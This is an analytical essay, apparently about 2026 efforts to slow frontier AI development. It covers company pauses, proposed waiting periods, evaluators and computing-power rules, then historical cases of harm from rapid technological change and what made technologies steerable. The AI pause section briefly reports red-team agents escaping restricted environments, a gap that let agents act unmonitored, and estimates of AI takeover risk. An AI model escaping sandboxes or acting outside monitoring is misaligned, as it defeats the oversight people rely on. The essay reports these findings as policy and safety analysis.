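| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's own decision |
| Anthropic, August | Reinforcement learning in some higher-risk settings | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Repairs to its defences, and tests of them |
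| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Due to end when Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | No end date | Due to end when Anthropic can detect misuse better |

During its September pause, OpenAI stopped training its frontier models and also stopped running them internally. The company set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found several ways out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed these and resumed work on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this on 23 October, three weeks later.

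Anthropic says no incident prompted its November delay, which makit the only such delay in the table. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It is unclear how far the delay will set back Anthropic's next model, because researchers can prepare data and test methods while they wait for a training run.

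There is little sign that the field as a whole slowed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's plan. Google thus kept releasing new frontier models while Anthropic was holding its own back, although the releases do not indicate whether Google's research was speeding up or slowing down.

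### Waiting periods and capability thresholds

On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each published proposals for a common pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and broader measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before companies used it to help build the next.

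Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, in which case the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days. They would probably delay progress by even less, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The experiment's main value is that Anthropic will learn whether it can enforce such a rule on its own staff.

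In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. They also want developers to prove their safeguards are sufficient before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the models. Amodei had suggested similar checkpoints in September.

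Thresholds require a measure of capability that every company accepts. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, used alongside other tests. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Pachocki has acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. The essay does not specify who would enforce the limits.

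### Evaluators inside companies

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish what they found, with some limits on confidential material. This access would let them check whether a company had stopped a training run.

The first results are mixed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI had evidently missed, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions without monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but as of October they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes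 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that companies have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Thezvi also warns that a company that does badly on tests and audits may face no consequences. This is the more serious problem, because even an evaluator with full access would have no power to stop a training run.

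### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published more detailed proposals in August. It called them tentative and said it had spent most of a week on them. The table combines the group's example figures with a list from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) of what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each rule.

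| Option | Rule | What a regulator would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares | At least 70 per cent of computing power serves customers and 25 per cent goes to published safety research | How the company classifies its computing power, and what it publishes |
| Older models only | AI may help with AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier | Which model the researchers use |
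| Risk cap | Each company may create an existential risk of at most 1 per cent a month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The group sees the pause as a stopgap while the government prepares one of the other rules. The pause is the easiest option to check, but companies could generate training data in advance and use it as soon as the pause ended.

Minimum shares would leave about 5 per cent of computing power for making models more capable, which would be a drastic change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, so customers' share would have to more than double. A fairly obvious way to evade the rule would be to sell computing power to a customer who uses it to produce training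 data and sells the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy data generated by outside AI systems or to train on their customers' data.

Safety research is hard to define, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would avoid the problem by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would then produce research that all its competitors could use. But publication might discourage companies from testing safety methods on their newest and most secret systems. The group suggests starting the allowance at 5 per cent and raising it gradually.

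The nine-month rule resembles the waiting period Amodei wants in law but is about three to five times as long. It would let the public use a model before the model worked on its successors. When a company only delays a release, the model works on its successors first. The rule would slow development most if AI research depended heavily on the newest models. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept the rule because they would expect it to slow development very little.

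The group prefers the risk cap in principle. In its example, AI takes 18 months to progress from automating all coding to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes control. The group thinks regulation might reduce this chance to about 40 per cent. If three companies each created a 1 per cent risk of takeover every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁴).

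However, a monthly cap does not limit total risk. If development took 30 months because companies slowed down, the same cap would allow a total risk of about 60 per cent. The group expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so companies might not use their full allowance, but a cap on the whole period would still match the group's aim better. Assessors would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, under pressure from companies that wanted a low number. The minimum shares look more practical for a first attempt at regulation, because auditors can at least measure computing power.

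The group believes that the US government could impose some form of pacing with almost no preparation. Its members disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now or wait until AI can automate all software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They all favour testing milder limits immediately.

### The case against slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is competition with China. Amodei wants to slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. If China came close,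 the United States could speed up again.

Nobody can test that estimate of a year without trying it. The objection is strong against a long American halt that China does not join, but much weaker against a delay of a few weeks. It also assumes that American companies can keep their models secret. If Chinese spies can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, the United States gains little by racing ahead, and time spent on security might lengthen its lead.

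An agreement with China would remove the objection, but Amodei's plan gives China little reason to sign one. He supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, so China would be agreeing to slow down while the United States tried to keep it behind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. In late September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which would help in an emergency but does not slow AI development.

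Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay. Some of the proposals would do less harm than this suggests, because companies would still sell their existing models. Under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, customers would get more computing power than before, though better models would reach them later.

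Others fear that limits would concentrate power. OpenAI argues that commercial competition helps prevent this, though it also wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei does not say how to control the regulators, and that rules for the largest developers would let those companies shape the law and shut out newcomers. Thresholds that apply only to frontier models would spare most small companies, but political abuse is a real danger. The AI Futures Project concedes that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and considers fixed shares of computing power harder to misuse.

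### Who controlled the pace

OpenAI and Anthropic were able to stop major parts of their work within days, and they accepted some commercial cost to do so. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Anthropic announced its delay even though it had listed its shares on the Nasdaq earlier in November. The shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not obviously punish the company for the delay.

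This amounts to a company controlling its own pace for a few weeks. A longer pause would be much harder to sustain alone, since the company's closest American rivals could overtake it within a few months. Anthropic's change of policy in February suggests that it had already concluded this. Its later pauses were useful, but nobody outside the company could have insisted on them or stopped it from ending them early.

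The US government is the obvious body to set a common pace for American companies, and it probably has the means. Trump's refusal is a political choice that he or a later president could reverse, and Congress could also pass a law like the one Amodei wants. For now, the people with authority over the whole American industry do not want to slow it, and the executives who say they want to slow it control only their own companies.

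## How often rapid change harmed those who depended on what it changed

The argument from rapid change ends with the claim that change tends to go badly for people who are affected by it but do not control it. Nobody knows yet how the 2026 attempts to slow AI will turn out, but enough time has passed to see the effects of most of the older cases. If the claim is right, a large share of those cases should have harmed the people who depended on what was changed.

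In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), David Manheim argues that the largest technological transitions hurt most of the people they immediately affected, even though later generations gained. His main cases are farming and industrialization. He says farming brought roughly 10,000 years of worse health and shorter lives, while industrialization brought closer to 100 bad years.

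His account of industry is partly wrong. He writes that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840, but in 1850 factory inspectors counted nearly 600,000 workers in textile factories, just under 3 per cent of the population of Great Britain. His figure probably covers all manufacturing, much of it done in workshops and homes. A hundred bad years is about right for hand spinners, whose work never came back, but too long for the average worker, whose real wages began to rise around 1840.

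Because these two cases had given Manheim the idea, he asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations. It listed farming, writing, metalworking, the fossil-fuel industrial revolution, and a bundle of electricity, computing and telecommunications. When he asked what each had done in the near term, it listed only benefits. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been a net loss for most of the people immediately affected, and it produced one for each. The case against writing, for example, was that it helped palaces and tax collectors long before it helped ordinary readers.

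He admits that this was a leading question and that ChatGPT had information about his earlier work. The answers show that someone can argue that harm occurred in each case, which is much weaker than evidence that it did.

Manheim also accepts some exceptions. Vaccines, sanitation and infection control helped people from the start, and refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles arguably did too. He rejected ChatGPT's suggestion of the printing press because of the religious wars that followed. His explanation is that the exceptions helped people directly, whereas technologies that change production or coordination tend to favour the powerful. This rule is hard to apply in advance. Refrigerators helped people directly by keeping food fresh, but they also leaked CFCs.

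### The skeletons of early farmers

Farming is Manheim's strongest example. As with British workers, the main evidence is adult height. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found that height fell in 14 separate analyses from several continents. In South Asia, men became about 9 centimetres shorter after people began to produce food, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*.

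Height also depends on genes, and migrants brought farming to much of Europe, so average height could have fallen simply because genetically shorter people moved in. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues tested this in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022), using 167 European skeletons that had also yielded DNA. They compared each person's height, estimated from the bones, with the height predicted from the DNA. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. When they adjusted further for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres, which could easily be due to chance. They had only 23 skeletons from before farming, and the DNA predicted height poorly.

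The timing also casts some doubt on the claim that farming caused the decline in height. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, measured 3,507 skeletons from seven regions and found that in some regions people had become shorter before they farmed. Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023) report in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* that the steepest decline around Italy began about 9,000 years ago, some 900 years before farming arrived. Average height there reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago and then recovered.

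Marks of illness on bones are even harder to interpret than height. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, explain that a disease takes time to mark a skeleton. A healthier population can therefore leave skeletons that show more signs of disease, because a child who dies within days leaves unmarked bones, while a stronger child who survives for years may leave scarred ones.

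Early farmers were probably less healthy than their predecessors in many places, but the harm does not seem to have lasted 10,000 years, at least for height in Europe. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes a gradual recovery over 6,000 years, based on 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe. Farming also allowed many more people to live, which average height does not measure.

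Even if farming did all the harm Manheim describes, that would not show that speed was to blame, because farming spread slowly. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) used dates from 735 sites to estimate that farming advanced by 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year, or about 35 to 80 kilometres in a 60-year lifetime. It took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to reach north-west Europe. *The Near-Eastern Roots of the Neolithic in South Asia* (Gangal, Sarson and Shukurov, 2014) gives a similar pace for farming's spread towards South Asia, about 0.65 kilometres a year.

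The change could still have been sudden for a particular band of hunter-gatherers when farmers arrived in their valley. If sudden change did more harm, height should have fallen most where migrants brought farming. Stock and colleagues found some support for this. Height stayed fairly stable in the Levant and China, where people domesticated crops themselves over thousands of years. But height rose in central Europe, where migrants brought farming.

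### Vaccines, clean water and electricity

The Covid-19 vaccines are a good counterexample because they spread much faster than farming or spinning machines. By December 2021, a year after the first national campaign began, more than half the world's population had received at least one dose. *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in that year, or 19.8 million counting all deaths above the normal level. These figures come from a model of what would have happened without vaccines, so they are uncertain by millions, but there is little doubt that the vaccines reduced deaths.

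Vaccines have also caused harm. In April 1955, soon after the United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, Cutter Laboratories sold batches that contained live virus. Paul Offit estimates in *The Cutter Incident* (2005) that they paralysed about 200 people and killed 10. Health officials had the company's vaccine withdrawn within about two weeks, and safer batches followed. Reported polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

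Two groups of economists agree that filtering water saved lives in American cities in the early twentieth century, but disagree about how many. David Cutler and Grant Miller originally credited filtration with 43 per cent of the fall in total mortality in the cities they studied. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, found that filtration reduced infant mortality by 11 to 12 per cent and that other measures, such as sewage treatment and milk standards, had no visible effect. They also found that 79 of the 410 infant death counts in Cutler and Miller's work were wrong, and that correcting them cut the estimated effect on infants by two-thirds. In a reply, Cutler and Miller (2022) corrected their data but still attributed 38 per cent of the fall in total mortality to filtration.

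Electricity also spread quickly. According to the Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States* (1975), the share of American homes with electricity rose from 35 per cent in 1920 to 68 per cent in 1930. On farms the share rose later, from 10 per cent in 1930 to 78 per cent in 1950. Households gained safer lighting, and electric pumps saved farm families much of the work of carrying water. Karen Clay, Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini (2016), in *Canary in a Coal Mine*, found that new coal-fired power stations brought health benefits where few homes had electricity, but that their smoke killed infants nearby where most homes already had it.

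In reply to a reader, Manheim accepted that electrification by itself was arguable, though he considers it a much smaller revolution without information technology. Whether electricity supports his thesis therefore depends on whether it is counted together with the internet.

### Eleven cases

The table adds these cases to the earlier ones. The last column describes how things went, in roughly the first generation, for those who depended on what changed. Some of these judgments are debatable.

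| Case | Time to spread | Who could have altered it | What people could undo | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming in Europe | Over 3,000 years | Nobody, for the continent as a whole | Little | Probably harmed |
| Machine spinning | About 50 years | Parliament, which declined to | Little | Harmed |
| Power looms | About 40 years | Parliament, which declined to | Little | Harmed |
| Leaded petrol | About 10 years | US government and a few companies | Its use, but not the damage to children | Harmed |
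| CFCs | Several decades | Governments and a few producers | Nearly all use at once, the ozone loss slowly | Mixed |
| Nuclear weapons | Under 7 years to first use | A few officials, later several governments | Warheads, but hardly the knowledge | Harmed |
| Recombinant DNA | About 10 years to the first drug | Scientists and their funders | Most research, by withholding grants | Helped |
| Automated share trading | About 10 years | Exchanges and regulators | Some trades | Mixed |
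| Covid-19 vaccines | About 1 year | Regulators and governments | Further use, but not doses already given | Helped |
| Water filtration in US cities | About 40 years | City governments | Its use, easily | Helped |
| Electricity in US homes | Share doubled in 10 years | Utilities and governments | Its use, at great cost | Mostly helped |

Automated trading counts as mixed because the crash of 2010 hurt small investors but the same technology had made ordinary trading cheaper. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld (2011) found that it made trading the shares of large companies cheaper. CFCs made household refrigerators safer but caused skin cancers decades later.

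On these verdicts, five of the eleven technologies clearly harmed those who depended on what they changed. Two of the six changes that took about ten years or less clearly did harm, compared with three of the five slower ones. Eleven cases are far too few to conclude that faster change is safer, but they also do not support the view that it is more harmful.

Control only partly explains which changes caused harm. Identifiable people directed the spread of leaded petrol and the use of the atomic bomb, while those who breathed the fumes or lived in Hiroshima had no say. Babies who drank filtered water also had no say, but it helped them. When people cannot influence a change to something they rely on, what happens to them depends on whether those in charge have a reason to protect them, which makes harm more likely but far from certain.

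The table also leaves out technologies that people held back. Mirror bacteria do not exist and edited embryos have produced only a few children, so neither has spread enough to be included. Because the table lists only technologies that spread, it makes successful control look rarer than it is.

### How the rate moves

Someone could get a very different figure from the same history by making other reasonable choices.

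The rate of harm depends on how the cases are counted. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) points out that it is unclear what counts as one development. If spinning and weaving are a single case, the rate of clear harm falls to four in ten. If the two mixed cases count as harmful, the rate rises to seven in eleven, or 64 per cent. With the mixed cases still counted as harmful, but without the four cases that this section adds to the earlier ones, it would be six in seven, or 86 per cent.

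A list compiled to illustrate danger cannot show how often rapid change does harm. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive AI assistance, matches 13 possible failures of superintelligent AI with episodes such as the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. The essay includes these episodes because they did serious harm, so the share of harmful cases is necessarily 100 per cent. Ordinary history books have a milder form of the same bias. Suppose half of all technological changes harm people who depend on what they change, but historians are five times as likely to write about the harmful ones. A reader would then find harm in five cases out of six.

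Whether a change counts as harmful depends partly on who counts as affected. Machine spinning harmed hundreds of thousands of hand spinners but gave millions of people cheaper clothes. If everyone who bought cloth counts equally, machine spinning was helpful overall. Clean water also had uneven effects. Healthcare Economist's *The impact of public health efforts on US Mortality* (2021) reports that chlorination had no observable effect on the deaths of White infants in American cities but reduced those of Black infants by 9 per cent. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* suggests that Black families may have been less able to boil or disinfect their water before chlorination.

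The skeletons used to study the effects of farming are mostly those of people who farmed. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* finds that few hunter-gatherers learned farming from their new neighbours. Hunter-gatherers who lost their hunting grounds may have suffered most, but the height of later farmers does not measure those losses.

Whether mechanization helped or harmed handloom weavers depends on when one measures its effects. Machine-spun yarn had begun to transform their trade by about 1790, and by 1800 they were in their golden age. Between 1830 and 1840 their number halved, and those who remained were poor. By 1940 their descendants were far better off than any weaver of 1790, since real wages had more than doubled between 1840 and 1900 alone.

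The 50-year verdict is the most relevant because the argument is about the people who live through a change. A weaver who died poor in 1845 gained nothing from his great-grandchildren's wages. But the ten-year verdict shows that judging a new technology by its first users can mislead, since they may be enjoying a boom that will not last.

The harm from a new technology does not always give way to benefit over time. The newsletter Slow Boring argues that ships that could cross the Atlantic were simply bad for the Inca, because the conquest that followed destroyed their society and left nobody to say that things had worked out in the end.

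Comparing people before and after a technological change can be misleading, because other things also affect how they fare. Power looms, for example, cannot explain most of the early fall in handloom weavers' pay. And if Crafts is right that population growth would have cut British wages without the machines, the machines helped the average worker much more than a comparison with 1770 suggests.

Whether nuclear weapons have done more harm than good could depend on whether they prevented a war between the great powers. If Waltz is right that fear of the bomb has kept these powers from fighting, it may have saved many more lives than it took at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Mueller accepts the same death toll for 1945 but argues that the great powers had little wish to fight anyway. If he is right, the bomb saved few lives.

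### Five harmful cases in six

Even if everyone agreed on these choices, a handful of cases would leave the base rate very uncertain. Suppose that Manheim's five transitions were all harmful, and that public health was the one exception. A simple way to estimate the underlying rate is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before looking at the cases. After *k* harmful cases out of *n*, the average estimate is

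(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = (5 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.75

Under these assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate of harm lies between about 0.42 and 0.96. Harm could therefore be slightly less common than benefit, or almost universal.

This calculation assumes the cases are independent, but technologies tend to build on one another and arise in the same circumstances. Ironworking and writing spread among people who already farmed, and spinners and weavers lived through the same wars under the same Parliament. If the five harmful transitions provide only as much information as two independent ones, the evidence is effectively two harmful cases out of three. The average estimate then falls to 0.60, and the interval widens to between about 0.19 and 0.93.

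The estimate is also reliable only if the cases were chosen fairly, and no formula can correct for a question that favors harmful cases. Adding more cases would narrow the interval, but if historians mostly record harmful changes, the estimate would still be too high. A better study would list technologies by a rule that ignores their outcomes, such as every invention that reached half of a country's households within 20 years, and only then find out how people fared. It would still need to treat technologies from 1800 with caution, since most countries then had no safety regulators and few voters.

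### Harm in transition and extinction

The history does support the weaker claim that major technological changes have often harmed identifiable groups of people for years or generations, including some changes that later made nearly everyone richer. Mechanised spinning harmed hand spinners and leaded fuel harmed children, whatever the benefits to cloth buyers and engines. This is a good reason to reject the idea that technology has always worked out well and so needs no attention, but it does not justify saying that the next rapid change has a 75 per cent chance of doing harm.

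Manheim's own forecast is similarly limited. He gives two-to-one odds that, if AI has led to at least a moderately good future by 2040, people will widely agree that it was clearly a net loss for some period along the way.

Past cases provide almost no information about the risk of human extinction. None of the eleven technologies caused it, and if one had, nobody would be alive to record it. With no extinctions in eleven cases, the formula above gives an average risk of 1 in 13 for each technology, but with none in 1,000 cases it gives 1 in 1,002. The result depends almost entirely on how many past inventions one counts. Anyone arguing that a technology could end humanity therefore has to explain how, as the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria tried to do.

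## What made some technologies steerable

Governments ended nearly all production of CFCs, but Parliament did little to help hand spinners, and the United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of nuclear warheads that endangered both countries. To explain such differences, some scholars argue that technology, or the competition around it, leaves people little choice. Others argue that particular people choose the form a technology takes.

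### Determinism and momentum

Technological determinism holds that techniques develop in an order of their own and then determine how society changes. In its strong form, human wishes affect neither process, while in its weak form, technology pushes society in certain directions but people can resist.

The political theorist Langdon Winner, whom critics often call a determinist, held a view closer to determinism's weak form. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he described people drifting from one unintended consequence to the next and adjusting their aims to suit the machines they already had. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he argued that a few technologies cannot work without a particular arrangement of power, as the atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command. Others merely suit one arrangement better than another, as solar panels suit local control.

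Winner was right that the bomb would be centrally controlled, since Truman took personal control of its use within days of Hiroshima. But strong determinism fails to explain how nuclear weapons spread, because most of the countries that explored them never built them. Weak determinism is consistent with this, but also with almost any other outcome.

In *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of early electricity supply, the historian Thomas Hughes argued that as a technical system grows, it gathers equipment, trained staff, investors and laws that keep it going. He called this momentum, and it is close to entrenchment.

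Momentum explains well why refrigerator makers took longer than aerosol makers to give up CFCs, but it explains the history of leaded petrol poorly. Control failed in 1925, when few drivers depended on the fuel, but succeeded in the 1970s, when nearly every filling station sold it and the much larger car industry needed unleaded petrol. So an entrenched technology can become easier to remove when it conflicts with the needs of a larger system.

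### Competition between states

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism for determinism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). A group can ignore a new technology until a rival adopts it and grows richer or stronger. The group must then follow or risk losing its customers, land or independence. Over time, the ways of living that compete well replace the others, even if nobody wanted this.

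In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe explained that historians who study individual decisions tend to miss this pressure because wars are rare, and the minutes of one company or ministry will seldom cover one. He compared them to scientists who study how wind makes ripples and dismiss a colleague's observation that the sea rises and falls with the Moon.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. In the seventeenth century its rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, brought gunmaking under central control, and Japanese firearms fell far behind Europe's. Dafoe exaggerates when he says the Japanese forgot how to make firearms, since gunsmiths kept producing matchlocks in small numbers. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, demanded trade and promised to come back with more ships. Within 15 years a revolution had removed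 the shoguns, and the new government began learning Western industry. Japan could safely neglect its weapons only while distance and the sea protected it.

Dafoe also cites Hughes's account of Britain, where small local power stations suited a tradition of local government until they became too expensive. He dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament created the board that built the national grid in 1926, so cost probably mattered more here than any immediate military threat.

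The theory explains why textile machinery left Britain despite an export ban and why the Soviet Union rushed to copy the bomb. It can also explain why South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes, since an American security guarantee reduced their need for a bomb. But no case can count against the theory if the only evidence that a country was under pressure or safe is whether it adopted the technology.

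A fair test has to measure competition separately from adoption. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied twenty technologies and found that countries adopted them faster when power was spread more evenly among states, which gives leaders more rivals to fear. This supports Dafoe on the average pace of adoption, but it does not show that any one country was unable to refuse a particular technology.

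Competitors also have a choice when two technologies work about equally well. Alcohol and lead both stopped engine knock, and a country that chose alcohol in 1925 would have been very unlikely to lose a war because of it.

### Choosing a direction

Scholars of the social shaping of technology study choices like the one between alcohol and lead. In a 1984 paper on the bicycle, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker showed that young men liked the high-wheeled model for its speed, while many women and older riders considered it dangerous. Designers tried many forms before the modern bicycle became generally accepted. Scholars using this approach would explain leaded petrol by asking who took part in the decision and what they wanted. General Motors, for example, wanted a product it could patent.

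The approach has more difficulty with machine spinning, which replaced most hand spinning in countries with very different politics. It can also overlook people who had no part in the decision, whom Genus and Stirling call "missing actors", a term they borrow from Winner. A historian who studied only the inventors and mill owners of the 1770s would leave out most of the people whose livelihoods were at stake.

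In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson argue more broadly that powerful people choose the direction of innovation and could choose a different one. Among the earlier cases, the clearest support comes from DuPont's research on replacements for CFCs, which the company resumed when it expected legal limits. Arkwright's water frame also gives some support. The historian Maxine Berg, in *The Age of Manufactures* (1985), describes it as originally a small machine that a person could turn by hand at home, but Arkwright licensed it only for mills with a thousand spindles. Different licences might have kept more spinning in cottages, but they could not have preserved most spinners' work, because each worker came to produce so much more yarn.

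People also cannot choose between directions they cannot foresee. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964, according to EIG's *AI*. Dafoe points out that steering requires someone to identify two routes that would both work and then predict where each would lead. Anyone who could reliably do even the first of these would have a great business.

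He still thinks it is worth trying to develop protective technologies earlier. His example is the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car because it does not need an engine. This kind of steering is easier than choosing between two industries, because it only requires someone to anticipate crashes.

### Increasing returns and the QWERTY keyboard

The economist Brian Arthur used a model in 1989 to show how small accidents could determine which of two competing technologies became dominant if each became more useful as more people adopted it. Economists call this condition increasing returns.

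Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Half the buyers prefer A. They value A at 10 and B at 5, plus 1 for each earlier buyer of the same technology. The other half have the opposite preference. At first everyone buys what they prefer. But once B is six buyers ahead, even a person who prefers A gets more from B, because 5 + 6 is greater than 10. From then on everyone buys B. If the two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, one technology will lock out the other after 36 purchases on average, and each is equally likely to win.

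The technology that wins may not be the better one. A might have improved enormously after its fiftieth sale, but nobody will find out if B takes over the market before then. Steering the market also becomes more expensive as B's lead grows. When B is six sales ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade the next person who prefers A to buy it. After another hundred sales of B, the subsidy would have to exceed 101.

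The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known supposed example of such lock-in. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that typists learned this layout because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work.

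Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy's comparison was unfair and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. A government study in 1956 found that retraining was not worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a better technology exists and switching would pay, somebody can profit by arranging the switch, as an employer could by retraining its own typists.

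Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right about keyboards, but their general argument holds only if whoever pays for the switch also benefits from it. A driver who bought unleaded petrol in 1960 would have protected other people's children and gained almost nothing himself. Entrenched technologies are more worrying when the harm falls on outsiders, because nobody profits from removing it.

Dafoe thinks that people often exaggerate path dependence, the influence of early choices on later ones. He notes that some basic ideas behind neural networks came long before computing power was cheap enough to make them useful, so earlier enthusiasm might have achieved little. Poor batteries probably held back early electric cars in the same way. Anyone who blames an early choice has to show that the alternative would have worked at the time.

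### Six factors in the cases

The theories point to several conditions that could make control easier. The table compares them across seven cases.

| Case | Producers | How outsiders could check | Substitute | Gain from defecting | Delay before harm shows | Political voice of those harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine spinning | Many | Visit the mill | Hand spinning, at much higher cost | Large | Under 15 years | Very weak |
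| Leaded petrol | One US seller of the additive until the late 1940s | Test the fuel | Alcohol | Small for a country, large for Ethyl | Decades for children | Weak |
| CFCs | Fewer than 20 large ones | Sample the air | Cheap for aerosols, slow to arrive for refrigerators | Modest | Decades | Strong in rich countries |
| Nuclear weapons | A few governments | Detect most tests, inspect plants | An ally's protection, for some | Possibly decisive | None | None for enemy civilians |
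| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories in 1974 | Mostly rely on self-reporting | Weakened bacteria | Scientific priority | Unknown in 1974 | Considerable |
| Automated share trading | Many traders, few exchanges | Read trading records | Slower trading | Large | Seconds | Considerable |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | A few companies | Only with inside access | Older models | Large | Uncertain | Divided |

Whether a technology can be steered seems to depend less on the number of producers than on whether an institution can control a point through which all the activity must pass. Share trading has thousands of participants, but regulators needed to change the rules of only a few exchanges. Leaded petrol had the most concentrated production of all, but that concentration helped its defenders.

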